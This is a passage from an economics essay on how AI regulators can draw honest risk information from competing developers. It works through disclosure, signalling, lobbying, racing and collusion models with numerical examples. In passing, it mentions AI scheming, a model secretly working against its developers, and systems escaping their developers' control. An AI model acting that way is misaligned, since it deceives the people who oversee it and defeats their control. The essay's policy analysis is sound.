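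Varying the questions can help even when the answers are verifiable. Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021), in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, consider someone who has to choose the better of two products using tests that show only whether a product's quality is above a threshold. A regulator might face this choice if it wanted to approve the safer of two models. If both products take the same test, the best test is one that half of all products pass, and it leads to the wrong choice 25% of the time. If one product instead takes a test that two thirds of products pass and the other takes a test that one third pass, the error rate falls to 17%. If the firms choose their own tests before they know how good their products are, the error rate is 23%.

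### When somebody wants each fact known

When evidence is verifiable, the regulator doesn't need to trust the developer that provides it, which changes what a second developer can contribute. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what the parties want and what they might be hiding, because unravelling can then bring out the relevant evidence from a single party. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

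Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full disclosure: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Whether AI developers meet this condition depends on the kind of danger they know about.

Some dangers are specific to one developer, such as an unreliable safety filter or poorly guarded model weights. A rival that can prove such a danger might gain customers if the regulator restricts that developer. Other dangers are common to the technology. If every company relies on the same kind of safety training and it turns out not to work, proof of this could lead to restrictions on all of them. A developer that reveals such a danger harms itself along with its rivals.

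### Specific dangers

Suppose the risk comes from one developer's model. That developer wants as little restriction as possible, as in variant B, and a rival wants that model restricted as much as possible. Each has proof of the exact risk with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Let s again be the restriction if neither shows evidence.

The developer shows its proof if the risk is below s, and the rival shows its own if the risk is above s. If neither shows proof, then the developer has none if the risk is below s, or the rival has none if it is above s. Each lacks proof 20% of the time, so silence is equally likely at every risk level, and s is 0.5. The regulator's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.083, or 0.017, compared with 0.032 when only the developer can provide proof.

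The rival provides evidence about the high-risk systems, which matter most. When a risk is above 0.69, the regulator sees proof of it 80% of the time with the rival, but never with the developer alone. With the rival, the regulator also doesn't need to be suspicious of silence, since its restriction in that case is 0.5, the same as a naive regulator would choose.

However, rivals will seldom know this much about each other's models. They can test a model that is on sale, but not one that its developer uses only internally. If the rival holds proof with probability 0.2, the restriction imposed for silence is 0.67 and the expected loss is 0.030, hardly better than without a rival. The rival's evidence also has to be verifiable, because the regulator should ignore an unsupported claim that a competitor's model is dangerous.

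### Common dangers

Now suppose that both developers' models have the same risk level and the regulator will restrict both equally. Each developer again holds proof with probability 0.8. Both want to show their proof if the risk is below s and hide it if the risk is above s, so neither wants the regulator to know when the risk is severe.

The second developer nevertheless helps a regulator that understands the situation. If the risk is below s, both developers stay silent only when both lack proof, which happens 4% of the time, so the earlier equation for a single developer applies with q = 0.96 instead of 0.8. The restriction on silence rises to 0.83, and the expected loss falls to 0.009. The loss is lower than in the case of the specific danger because two developers could have proved the technology safe, and their joint silence is strong evidence that it isn't.

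But the regulator has to act on that inference without seeing proof. When the risk is above 0.83, at least one developer can prove it in 96% of cases, but neither discloses the proof. The improvement also depends on the two developers getting their evidence independently. If they rely on the same public test, so that either both have proof or neither does, the loss is 0.032, the same as with one developer.

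The table shows how the comparison changes when the regulator is naive, or when developers can prove danger but not safety. Each developer has a 0.8 probability of holding whatever proof can exist.

| Regulator's expected loss | One developer | Specific danger, with a rival | Common danger, two developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk level is provable, and the regulator interprets silence correctly | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
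| Any risk level is provable, but the regulator infers nothing from silence | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Only danger is provable, and the regulator interprets silence correctly | 0.083 | 0.032 | 0.083 |

The second row illustrates Milgrom and Roberts's point that opposed interests among developers can make up for a regulator's lack of sophistication. A naive regulator does as well as a sophisticated one if a rival wants to expose the danger, but does badly if both developers want to hide it. In the third row, the developers face a common danger and neither wants to disclose anything, so the regulator learns nothing by asking both. A rival with proof of a specific danger would still disclose it.

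The bottom row seems closest to the most serious AI risks, where danger is much easier to prove than safety. For those risks, a regulator can expect useful evidence from a competitor only if the danger is specific.

Many real dangers are partly specific to one developer and partly shared with others. Suppose that a rival gains 0.3 for each unit of restriction on the developer it exposes and loses 1 for each unit of restriction on itself. If the evidence leads the regulator to restrict the exposed developer by an extra 0.5 and the rival by an extra 0.1, the rival gains 0.15 and loses 0.1, so it speaks up. If the regulator instead restricts the rival by an extra 0.2, the rival keeps quiet. With these payoffs, exposing a competitor is worthwhile only if the rival's extra restriction is less than 30% of the competitor's. A regulator that wants developers to report on each other could therefore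 promise not to draw hasty conclusions about the company that supplies the evidence. But if the evidence shows that the rival's own model is dangerous, the regulator would have to ignore part of what it had learned to keep that promise.

### When lying is possible but costly

Developers' reports usually fall between cheap talk and proof. A company can exaggerate its test results, but a large exaggeration takes more work and puts its reputation at greater risk than a small one. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two sources that both know the truth but want opposite decisions, where larger lies are harder or riskier to tell. The decision maker has only two options, such as allowing an AI model or banning it.

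In every equilibrium, at least one source sometimes lies. In some equilibria the decision maker still always makes the right choice, but these rely on implausible reactions to unexpected reports and break down when small errors are possible. In the equilibria without these problems, both sources tell the truth about clear cases, because the lie needed to change the decision would hurt the source more than the changed decision would help it. In closer cases, each source lies some of the time.

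Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, ask when a second source improves the decision. In one of their examples, restated here for AI, a system's merit is its benefit minus its harm, and most systems have a merit between −2 and 2. The regulator wants to allow systems with a merit above 0. The developer wants to release anything above −1, and a critic wants to ban anything below 1. If either of them lies, the lie lowers that party's utility by the square of its size.

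If only the developer reports, it can claim a merit of 0.39 for every system between −0.39 and 0.39. These systems have an average merit of 0, so the regulator is willing to allow them all, including the half with negative merit. A developer whose system has a merit of −0.39 gains 0.61 from releasing it and loses the same amount by lying, so developers with worse systems don't make this claim.

If the critic reports too, both tell the truth about systems outside this range. Within it, the regulator follows whichever report is further from 0. It now bans some good systems as well as allowing some bad ones. It is wrong about half the time in the closest cases, but those mistakes do little harm. The regulator's expected loss, by Sanesi and Vaccari's formulas, is about a fifth of what it was with the developer alone.

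They prove that an opposed second source helps if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, as in this example, the two sources have equal and opposite biases and equal costs of lying, and the decision maker treats good and bad cases as equally likely and equally important. The second is that the added source's cost of lying is high enough. Its bias can then be of any fixed size, because it will rarely lie if lying is very costly, and its presence still limits what the developer can get away with. They give no general figure for how high the cost must be. The second condition suggests that a regulator should choose a critic with a reputation to lose, such as an established research institute, over one that could make reckless claims and disappear.

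Both results compare two sources with the least informative outcome that a single source can produce. A more sceptical regulator may not need the critic. In the example, suppose it allows a system only if the developer claims a merit of at least 1. A developer with a bad system would have to exaggerate by more than 1, and would lose more from the lie than it gained from the release. A developer with a good system is willing to exaggerate by up to 1, which is enough to meet the standard. The regulator then makes the right decision every time with only one source, even though most of the developers it approves exaggerate. Sanesi and Vaccari's method for choosing between equilibria rules this outcome out, on the grounds that a claim just below 1 ought to be nearly as convincing. But a regulator that could commit to the standard in advance wouldn't have to accept that argument. It would need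 to know how much developers gain from a release and how much they lose by lying, and if it set the standard too high it would ban good systems.

None of these results covers two sources that want the same decision, as developers facing a common danger do. To find a source with opposing interests, the regulator would have to ask parties that the danger could harm but the restriction wouldn't bind, such as hospitals exposed to cyberattacks or their insurers. These parties usually know much less than the developers do.

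## Does a more competitive industry tell the regulator more?

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that if companies can only talk, the regulator may learn less as more of them compete. A rival that wants a danger exposed can be useful to the regulator, but competition also changes what each company stands to gain from the regulator's decision.

### One incumbent and several entrants

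In their model, a regulator decides whether to approve or ban a whole technology. One company, the incumbent, leads the market with a product based on the old technology. The others, the entrants, earn nothing as long as the new technology is banned. If the regulator approves it, every company offers a new product, and the company with the best one takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to its product's quality. The other companies earn nothing, and the incumbent can be one of them.

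The companies know how good all the new products would be, while the regulator knows only the odds, which are the same for every company. The regulator wants the winning product to be good, whichever company makes it, and suffers a large extra loss if the quality falls below a certain level. This loss represents harm to society, and the companies don't share it. Each company can recommend approval, recommend a ban or say nothing. The companies can't offer proof, no money changes hands, and the regulator can't commit to a response in advance.

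"Competition" here means the number of companies with a product for the new market. If only the incumbent has one, the regulator learns everything it needs. The incumbent will keep the market either way, so it recommends the new technology exactly when its new product would be better than its current one, which is also when the regulator wants the new technology.

An entrant breaks this alignment. Suppose the incumbent's current product has quality 1, and a new product with quality below 0.5 would be harmful.

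| Incumbent's new product | Entrant's new product | Best decision | Incumbent recommends | Entrant recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | Approve | Approval | Nothing |
| 1.5 | 2 | Approve | A ban | Approval |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Ban | A ban | Approval |

The regulator hears the same recommendations in the last two rows, although it should approve the technology in one and ban it in the other. The incumbent never recommends a harmful technology, because it would give up a better product, but it hides good technologies that would cost it the market. The entrant recommends approval whenever it would win, however bad its product is. The regulator can learn from the entrant's recommendation who would win, but nothing about quality, because a winning product is equally likely to come from an entrant whether it is good or bad.

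The regulator's response depends on what it would have done without advice. If it would have banned the technology, only the incumbent can change its mind. If it would have approved the technology, it changes its mind only when no company recommends approval. It can then infer from the entrants' silence that the incumbent would win the new market. Since the incumbent still prefers a ban, the new product must be worse than the current one.

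### What each extra competitor does

Suppose the quality of each new product follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that modest products are common and excellent ones rare. Suppose also that the regulator won't accept any risk of harm. It then approves only if the incumbent's new product is both the best of the new ones and better than the current one. With n companies, the chance of this is

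(1 − Fⁿ) / n,

where F is the chance that any one new product is worse than the current one, here 63%. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one new product is an improvement. Dividing by n gives the chance that the best one also belongs to the incumbent.

| Companies | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance of approval | Regulator's gain if it knew everything | Actual gain |
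|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 90% | 18% | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 99% | 10% | 1.93 | 0.19 |

Each extra competitor makes the new technology more valuable and approval less likely. Callander and Li prove that for a regulator this cautious, the chance of approval falls towards zero as the number of companies grows. They contrast this with Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that newcomers have more reason to innovate than incumbents because they have no existing profits to lose. In their model, the regulator can't believe a newcomer for that same reason.

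A less cautious regulator switches to approving by default once there are enough companies. If harm lowers its payoff by 100, its average payoff falls from 1.37 with one company to 1.28 with four. With five, the chance that even the best new product is harmful drops below 1%, so the regulator approves unless it learns something bad, and its average payoff rises to 1.53. It now makes the opposite mistake and approves four in five harmful technologies, because it learns that a technology is harmful only if the incumbent would have won the new market.

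Below the level of competition at which the default switches, the regulator does best by giving the incumbent a monopoly. Above it, more competition can help, but Callander and Li doubt that a regulator can attract enough companies, because entrants will invest only if they expect approval and the regulator will approve only if many have invested.

The historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the leading company in AM radio, told the American regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM and with television. The regulator restricted FM, which delayed its spread by more than a decade. A regulator that can choose between several forms of approval has a similar problem. In the model, a very cautious regulator also follows the incumbent's advice on the rules, and the incumbent recommends whichever rules suit its own product.

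### Why the companies don't correct one another

In theory, two developers that know the same facts can keep each other honest. Callander and Li's model has a similar equilibrium with three or more companies, in which all of them recommend whatever is best for society and the regulator ignores any single dissenter. Most companies would have no reason to lie because they earn nothing under either decision.

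Companies with no stake in the decision have no reason to speak up. Callander and Li assume that they stay silent, while every other company recommends what it wants. This assumption selects the pessimistic equilibrium, but the proofs don't rule out the honest one. The assumption seems fair for lobbying, which companies do voluntarily and at their own expense, but it fits less well if the regulator can compel answers. With ten companies, at least eight have no stake in the decision, and a regulator that questioned all ten might get the truth from those eight. Real companies would rarely be so indifferent, since a company that loses in one market may hope to win in the next.

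Verifiable evidence, which Callander and Li exclude, would change the result more reliably. Suppose each company in the two-company case could prove how good every new product was. With qualities of 1.5 and 2, the entrant would prove that its product was an improvement. With qualities of 0.2 and 0.4, the incumbent would prove that the entrant's product was harmful. In every case, at least one company would want the regulator to know the truth, and the regulator's gain would double from 0.33 to 0.67. So competition can increase what a regulator learns when companies can prove their claims, even though it can reduce what the regulator learns when they can't.

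### Changing the market to improve the advice

Callander and Li propose three changes to the market that would make the advice more useful. One is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. An incumbent that expects to lose the market afterwards may still recommend approval if it would earn enough profit in the meantime. If each year's profit counts 90% as much as the previous year's, a ten-year monopoly is enough once the incumbent's new product is 1.54 times as good as its current one. With a five-year monopoly, the new product must be 2.44 times as good. With ten companies, the ten-year monopoly raises the chance of approval from 10% to 22%. Entrants can compete once the monopoly ends. This resembles a patent, except that it may reward a company with a worse product for not blocking a better one.

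Competition could also increase in the old market. Whichever company wins there has something to lose, so the regulator can believe that company when it recommends the new technology. A newcomer could therefore earn credibility by first succeeding with an ordinary product.

The most effective change in the model is to let the incumbent buy its strongest rival. An entrant whose product has a quality of 2 can't persuade the regulator to approve it, so the product is worthless to the entrant, which will sell for nothing. The incumbent can then recommend approval, and the regulator will believe it. This would raise the regulator's actual gain to the full possible gain in every row of the table above. But Callander and Li acknowledge that an entrant that expects to sell for nothing has no reason to develop the product. Their model also leaves out most of the usual objections to mergers, such as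 higher prices. They ask whether companies barred from merging could get the same result through another agreement, or whether entrants could become credible by coordinating their lobbying, but they answer neither question.

In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) summarises the earlier result as showing that it is difficult to extract information from AI companies, and more difficult the more they compete. Callander nevertheless hopes that market competition will divide the industry politically and lead companies to reveal more through lobbying. The two statements are compatible if the divided companies want different decisions. In Callander and Li's model, no entrant ever wants a ban, so adding entrants doesn't add opposing interests. Callander suggests separating the parts of the industry with the most money from those with many jobs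 and a popular message. This might produce companies with opposed interests, but Callander doesn't model what they would tell the regulator.

### How well does the model fit AI?

Callander and Li consider AI the clearest example of the problem they describe. Many companies are developing it, policymakers know little about it, and the companies are eager to advise on the rules. As evidence that a company might mislead a regulator, they cite the OpenAI board's 2023 statement that its chief executive had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

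However, the regulator can trust a monopolist only because the model assumes that the harmful products are also the least profitable. That's reasonable for an AI system that is unreliable or escapes its developer's control, because customers would avoid an unreliable system and an escaped one could ruin the company. It's a poor assumption about misuse, because an AI system that is better at finding flaws in software is worth more to honest customers and is also more dangerous in the hands of criminals. An incumbent with such a system would recommend approval for the same reason as an entrant, so the regulator would learn nothing from a monopolist's recommendation.

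Entrants are more credible when the company that causes the harm also suffers from it. Suppose a harmful product would cost the winner more than it earned. An entrant would then recommend approval only if its product had a quality of at least 0.5, and even a regulator that accepted no risk of harm could act on that recommendation. With two companies, the regulator would gain 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, compared with 0.33 when entrants have nothing to lose. Competition would do little damage to the advice. This is the optimistic case for AI, and the harm must be large for the company itself, not just for the public.

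The model also treats each company's product as a separate draw, so with many competitors, the best product is very unlikely to be harmful. But AI developers use similar methods, so one flaw could affect them all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole technology is harmful whoever wins. If harm means a loss of 100 for the regulator, this risk alone adds an average loss of 5, and the regulator would want 227 competitors before it approved by default.

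When companies can't foresee such a danger either, Callander and Li find that a little competition may help. For example, a 1.25% chance of an unforeseeable harm gives the regulator an expected loss of 1.25. A product recommended by a monopolist has an average quality of 2, only 1 more than the current product, so the regulator rejects it. An incumbent with three rivals recommends approval only if it would beat them all, which raises the average quality to 2.34 and makes the gain just large enough for the regulator to approve.

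The AI industry also has several companies with current products to protect, whereas Callander and Li's model has only one. They expect having several to give the regulator more advisers it can believe, each reporting on only part of the market. Their result doesn't apply to decisions about a single company's AI model, such as the limit on GPT-5.6 Sol, because approving one AI model doesn't open the market to other companies' models.

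### When one developer warns another

Developers could also share warnings with each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from 2026, considers two competing AI labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper finds that labs set the level of risk at which they would act too high, because they fear losing their place in the race. It calls this a hysteresis trap. (Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after the conditions for it have changed.)

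A small example shows how such a trap can arise. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two labs 20 and the safety project costs each lab 1. If both labs carry it out, they prevent the disaster, and if only one does, the chance of a disaster halves. A lab that acts alone also falls behind and loses 3 to its rival. Whatever the other lab does, acting therefore costs a lab 4 more than not acting, and it reduces the lab's expected loss from a disaster by 10 times the chance of a disaster if neither acts. A lab acts only if that chance is above 40%, although both would gain from acting together at anything above 5%. If their evidence puts the chance at 30%, neither lab acts, even though both know they would be better off acting together.

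Even an accident might not change this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-take-all race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable. In the example, an accident that raised both labs' estimates from 10% to 30% would have no effect.

A warning can also fail because the rival doesn't believe it. In the example, a lab gains 3 if its rival acts alone, even if there is no danger, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the true risk is either 10% or 50%, and the rival thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is 50%. If the first lab would warn of a 50% risk in either case, the rival learns nothing from the warning, so it keeps its estimate of 18% and carries on.

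If the rival can repeat the test and has some chance of exposing an exaggerated warning, a warning that survives this check becomes more credible. But the rival's estimate passes 40% only if the check exposes at least 92% of exaggerations. This helps explain why, according to the early-warning paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A rival whose models are nearly as advanced can look for the same behaviour in them, while one that is far behind has to rely on the leader's report, even though the leader is most likely to see a new danger first.

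Labs may make this worse by choosing what to show. The paper finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A developer that wants a lenient regulator has a reason to pick its most reassuring results, while one that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to pick its most alarming ones. A regulator that received both selections could compare them. The paper also examines how easily labs could manipulate current early warning systems. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about AI scheming (a model secretly working against its developers).

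A regulator could help with both problems. It could check the evidence, so that the rival didn't have to trust the lab that supplied it, and it could require both labs to carry out the project. A lab that expected the requirement to bind both equally would gain from reporting a risk of 10%, because avoiding the disaster would be worth 2 to it and the project would cost 1.

### Who else sees the reports?

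What developers disclose may reach their rivals as well as the regulator, and this can change how fast they race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that developers compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, which leaves more room for safety, but may compete harder when they learn they are close.

Other models suggest that openness helps if it is fast and complete. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the risk that their speed adds. Each lab races harder when there are more of them. In an illustrative calculation, three labs get through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead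 and all would slow to the coordinated pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that the longer a developer can keep a new capability internal, the more it gains from breaking an agreement to go slowly, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can each permanently stop development. A company weighs the growth in its profits from continuing against the added risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If another month of development would raise its profits by 5% if its rival stood still, and would add a 3% risk of disaster, it continues. If the risk were 7%, it would prefer to stop, but only if its rival stopped too. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the time the risk overtakes the growth in profits. If they learn this too slowly, both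 may continue until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each has too little trust that the other is rational.

However, faster news doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, it can tempt each company to wait until it sees the other stop, which can prevent an early stop that would otherwise be possible. Even so, a regulator in this position would want to know whether each developer was still training larger models, and to pass that on quickly. A developer's training activity is also easier to verify than its opinion about the risk.

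### Warning of a danger while building it

Several AI developers warn publicly that their technology could be catastrophic but continue to develop it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" and raised unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build its successors. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that an even stronger model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

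A developer can consistently call for rules and continue to build if it would like everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that also explains why AI leaders call for rules while continuing to build.

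Whether the regulator can believe a developer depends partly on whom the regulator's response will restrict. Suppose a new kind of model carries a risk r of a catastrophe in which the developer would lose 10. All values of r are equally likely. Launching is worth 3 to the developer if no rival launches and 1 if one does. The regulator accepts risks up to 0.2.

A developer without rivals wants to launch if the risk r is below 0.3. When it says "safe", the average risk is 0.15, so the regulator can believe it. If there is instead an 80% chance that a rival will launch a model with the same flaw whatever this developer does, launching is worth only 1.4 on average. But holding back then removes only a fifth of the danger to the developer, so it wants to launch at any risk up to 0.7. The average risk when it says "safe" rises to 0.35, and the regulator should ignore the assurance. The same is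 true whenever the chance of a rival launch is above 50%, even though the catastrophe would hurt the developer as much as before.

If the regulator's decision binds both developers, a ban removes the whole danger. Each developer gives up a launch worth only 1, so it wants the technology released only if r is below 0.1. It will warn about anything riskier, and the regulator can believe both its warnings and its assurances. So the same developer is credible about the same danger when the regulator's decision covers the whole industry, but not when it covers only the company that reports.

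Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also delay launches, because companies sometimes wait to learn from their rivals' experience. But a race to launch too early becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike, which is also when one company's restraint reduces the danger least.

Companies may also issue public warnings out of self-interest. An incumbent that expects to lose its market also calls for a ban, as RCA did. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model. In the article, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, blames the developers for the race itself. He argues that they stalled binding regulation for years and could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments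 into law. A regulator can partly test a company's motives by looking at the rule it supports. A warning deserves more weight when the company asks for a limit on its own largest models than when it asks for a licence that only newcomers would struggle to get.

No national regulator can bind every developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same fear among American labs and policymakers. If a foreign rival is likely to launch a model with the same flaw anyway, a domestic ban leaves most of the danger in place, and American developers lose their market. They have much the same reason to play down the risk as a company that faces a restriction alone.

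## What changes when developers agree on what to say?

Callander and Li left open whether companies that can't merge could become more credible by coordinating their lobbying. The answer depends on what they coordinate. A coalition of developers that coordinate what they tell the regulator can pool knowledge that no member has alone, but it can also keep all its members quiet about what they have learned.

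### Shared knowledge and shared silence

Suppose three developers use similar training methods, and there is a 10% chance that those methods have a hidden fault. If the fault exists, each developer has a 50% chance of seeing a strange incident within a year. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. A developer that sees an incident should put the chance of a fault at 36%, which may not be enough to prompt a warning. If all three have seen one and tell each other, the figure rises to 93%. But the regulator benefits only if the developers tell it what they have learned.

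A danger specific to one developer shows the two effects separately. As before, suppose that the developer and a rival each have a 0.8 probability of holding proof of how high the risk is, and that the rival would normally want to expose a high risk. Now the rival agrees to stay silent if the developer will do the same when the rival's own model has a problem. The rival may also give its proof to the developer, which shows the proof to the regulator if it is reassuring.

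| Regulator's expected loss | No pact | Pact the regulator knows about | Secret pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk level is provable, and the rival only keeps quiet | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Any risk level is provable, and the rival also hands over its proof | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| Only danger is provable | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.120 |

An agreement between the two companies can help a regulator that knows about it. If the companies pool their evidence, their silence becomes a strong sign of high risk, as it was when both faced a common risk. This doesn't work if they can prove only that risk is high, because then they never disclose anything.

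The regulator does worst when developers secretly agree to stay silent and only danger can be proved. Without a pact, a rival's silence suggests lower risk, so the regulator is right to lower the restriction to 0.31. With a secret pact, the regulator still lowers it to 0.31, even though the silence is no longer evidence of lower risk, and does worse than if it had known nothing.

A pact matters less when the danger is common to all developers, because each of them already wants to hide it.

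### When both developers report 0.5

The two developers in variant A who both know that the risk is 0.6 can settle on reporting 0.5 without a contract or even a meeting. If the regulator has committed to follow the higher of their reports, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is a report of 0.5 from both. A developer that reported less than 0.5 would not change the restriction, and one that reported more would raise it above the level it wants. Both developers prefer this equilibrium to the honest one because it gives them exactly the restriction they want.

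The regulator's expected loss is then 0.01, the same as when it lets a single developer choose any restriction. The same remedy, a minimum restriction of 0.1, reduces this to 0.0087.

If the regulator hasn't bound itself to a rule, it will correct a joint report it knows is too low. Like a single biased speaker, the coalition can then credibly say only "low" or "high", so the regulator's expected loss returns to about 0.031. A regulator that faces a coalition therefore still gains from commitment, as long as the developers' bias is small. In variant B, two developers facing the higher-report rule would both report zero every time. A regulator bound by that rule would have an expected loss of 0.333, four times its loss if it ignored the reports.

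Contracts between developers matter more when their biases differ. Suppose one developer wants a restriction 0.1 below the regulator's preferred level and the other wants one 0.3 below. At a risk of 0.6, the more cautious developer reports 0.5, and the other can't lower the restriction alone. If both agreed to report 0.4, the cautious developer would lose 0.01 and the other would gain 0.03, so the less cautious developer could pay the cautious one to join. The regulator's loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.04. Payments between developers can make a coalition more harmful even when the regulator can neither pay nor charge anyone.

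### How long can silence last?

A pact to hide each other's problems is harder to keep than a joint report of 0.5, because a member may gain customers by exposing the others. Suppose silence is worth 1 to each developer in every period, while exposing the others brings an extra gain of 3 once and ends the pact. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a developer gives to each period relative to the one before. The later periods are then worth δ/(1 − δ) to it, and silence holds if

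δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 0.75.

A developer that expects the next year to decide who wins the AI race may well be less patient than that. The race makes companies careless about safety, and it could also make them worse at keeping each other's secrets.

Silence is harder to keep when the pact has more members, because a developer that speaks up can take customers from more rivals and because more companies could leak the secret. The table shows a case in which each exposed rival is worth 3, δ is 0.9, and each member has a 5% chance per period of an accidental leak that ends the pact. The risk of leaks reduces the weight members can give to the future.

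| Members | Weight needed for silence | Weight left after leaks | Does silence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | No |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.73 | No |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.66 | No |

These figures apply to dangers specific to one company. If a company that exposes a danger would face the same restriction as the others, it gains nothing by speaking up, and a group of any size can stay silent.

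The pact must also benefit its members as a group. Suppose three developers in variant B have risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and can prove them. If all stay silent and the regulator knows about the pact, it restricts each at the average, 0.5. The safest developer is then restricted by 0.4 more than if it had proved its risk, and the most dangerous by 0.4 less. The group gains nothing overall, and the safest member would do better to leave. Silence benefits the group overall only if the regulator underestimates the risks its members are hiding or allows systems by default.

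### Private channels and leniency

The regulator can weaken a pact by letting developers report in confidence, because the members can punish an informer only if they can identify it. With a δ of 0.9, the later periods are worth 9, so a developer gains by informing if the others have less than a one-in-three chance of identifying it. In a group of two, the other member will know at once, unless an employee or an outside evaluator could have been the source. A regulator that regularly hears from employees and evaluators therefore also makes it harder to identify a developer that informs.

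Competition authorities have also long fought cartels by sparing the first member that confesses. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the agreement.

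Without fines, the regulator has to reward the first developer to report with a lighter restriction. If this leniency is worth 2 to the developer, its gain from reporting rises from 3 to 5, and the discount factor needed to sustain silence rises from 0.75 to 0.83. Leniency also makes developers afraid that others will report first. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, that a developer exposed by someone else loses 4, and that if both report, each has an even chance of being first. With leniency, a developer reports if it thinks the other is more than 47% likely to do so, compared with 63% without it.

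Relaxing a restriction on a dangerous model might make people less safe, whereas waiving a fine doesn't. If the reporting developer has the same problem as the others, the regulator is rewarding it with permission to run a risk. Suppose the first developer to report needs a restriction 0.2 lighter than its rival's to make reporting worthwhile. If both models have the same risk and the regulator gives the whole reduction to the reporting developer, the regulator's loss is 0.04. Restricting that developer 0.1 too little and the rival 0.1 too much lowers the loss to 0.02. A better reward, such as a faster review of the developer's next product, would leave the dangerous model fully restricted.

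Leniency can also undermine confidentiality, because the other members can work out who informed on them by seeing whose restriction is lighter. In the example with a δ of 0.9, a developer sure to be identified would need leniency worth 6 to gain from speaking up. Good confidentiality can achieve the same result without relaxing any restriction.

### Rules that survive collusion

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed a general theory of the problem in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997) and *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000). In their models, the parties that report to a regulator can first sign a secret side contract, which fixes what each will say and what they will pay each other. A mechanism is collusion-proof if the parties gain nothing from such a contract. They show that, in their setting, the regulator can limit its search to collusion-proof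 mechanisms, because it can build the result of any joint manipulation into the rules. The reasoning is similar to that behind the revelation principle, which covers a single liar.

Colluding parties may also keep secrets from each other. A developer negotiating a joint statement can overstate how safe its model is to get better terms, and the bargaining may fail. Laffont and Martimort show that a regulator can exploit this friction. But collusion hurts the regulator when the parties' information is related, as it would be for developers studying the same danger. If the parties acted separately, the regulator could use payments that depend on how their reports compare. Collusion makes those payments much less effective.

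Most of this theory relies on payments, and the running example shows how much the regulator loses without them. Suppose both developers in variant A know the risk and always act together. Any rule that bases a restriction on their two reports then works like delegation to a single developer, so a second report doesn't help, and the regulator's expected loss can't fall below 0.0087. With payments, the regulator could charge each developer the same fee that made a single developer report honestly. Honesty would then minimise each developer's total cost, and therefore the coalition's, so the regulator's loss would be zero.

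In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026), a coalition is a group of possible types of a single sender, such as "a developer whose model is safe" and "a developer whose model is dangerous", rather than a group of developers. The paper's result still bears on how to interpret silence from developers that agree on what to say. In one example, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the voter. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the better challenger, 0 from electing the worse one and 0.9 from re-electing the incumbent. The incumbent wants to stay in office and so prefers to reveal nothing, whichever challenger is better.

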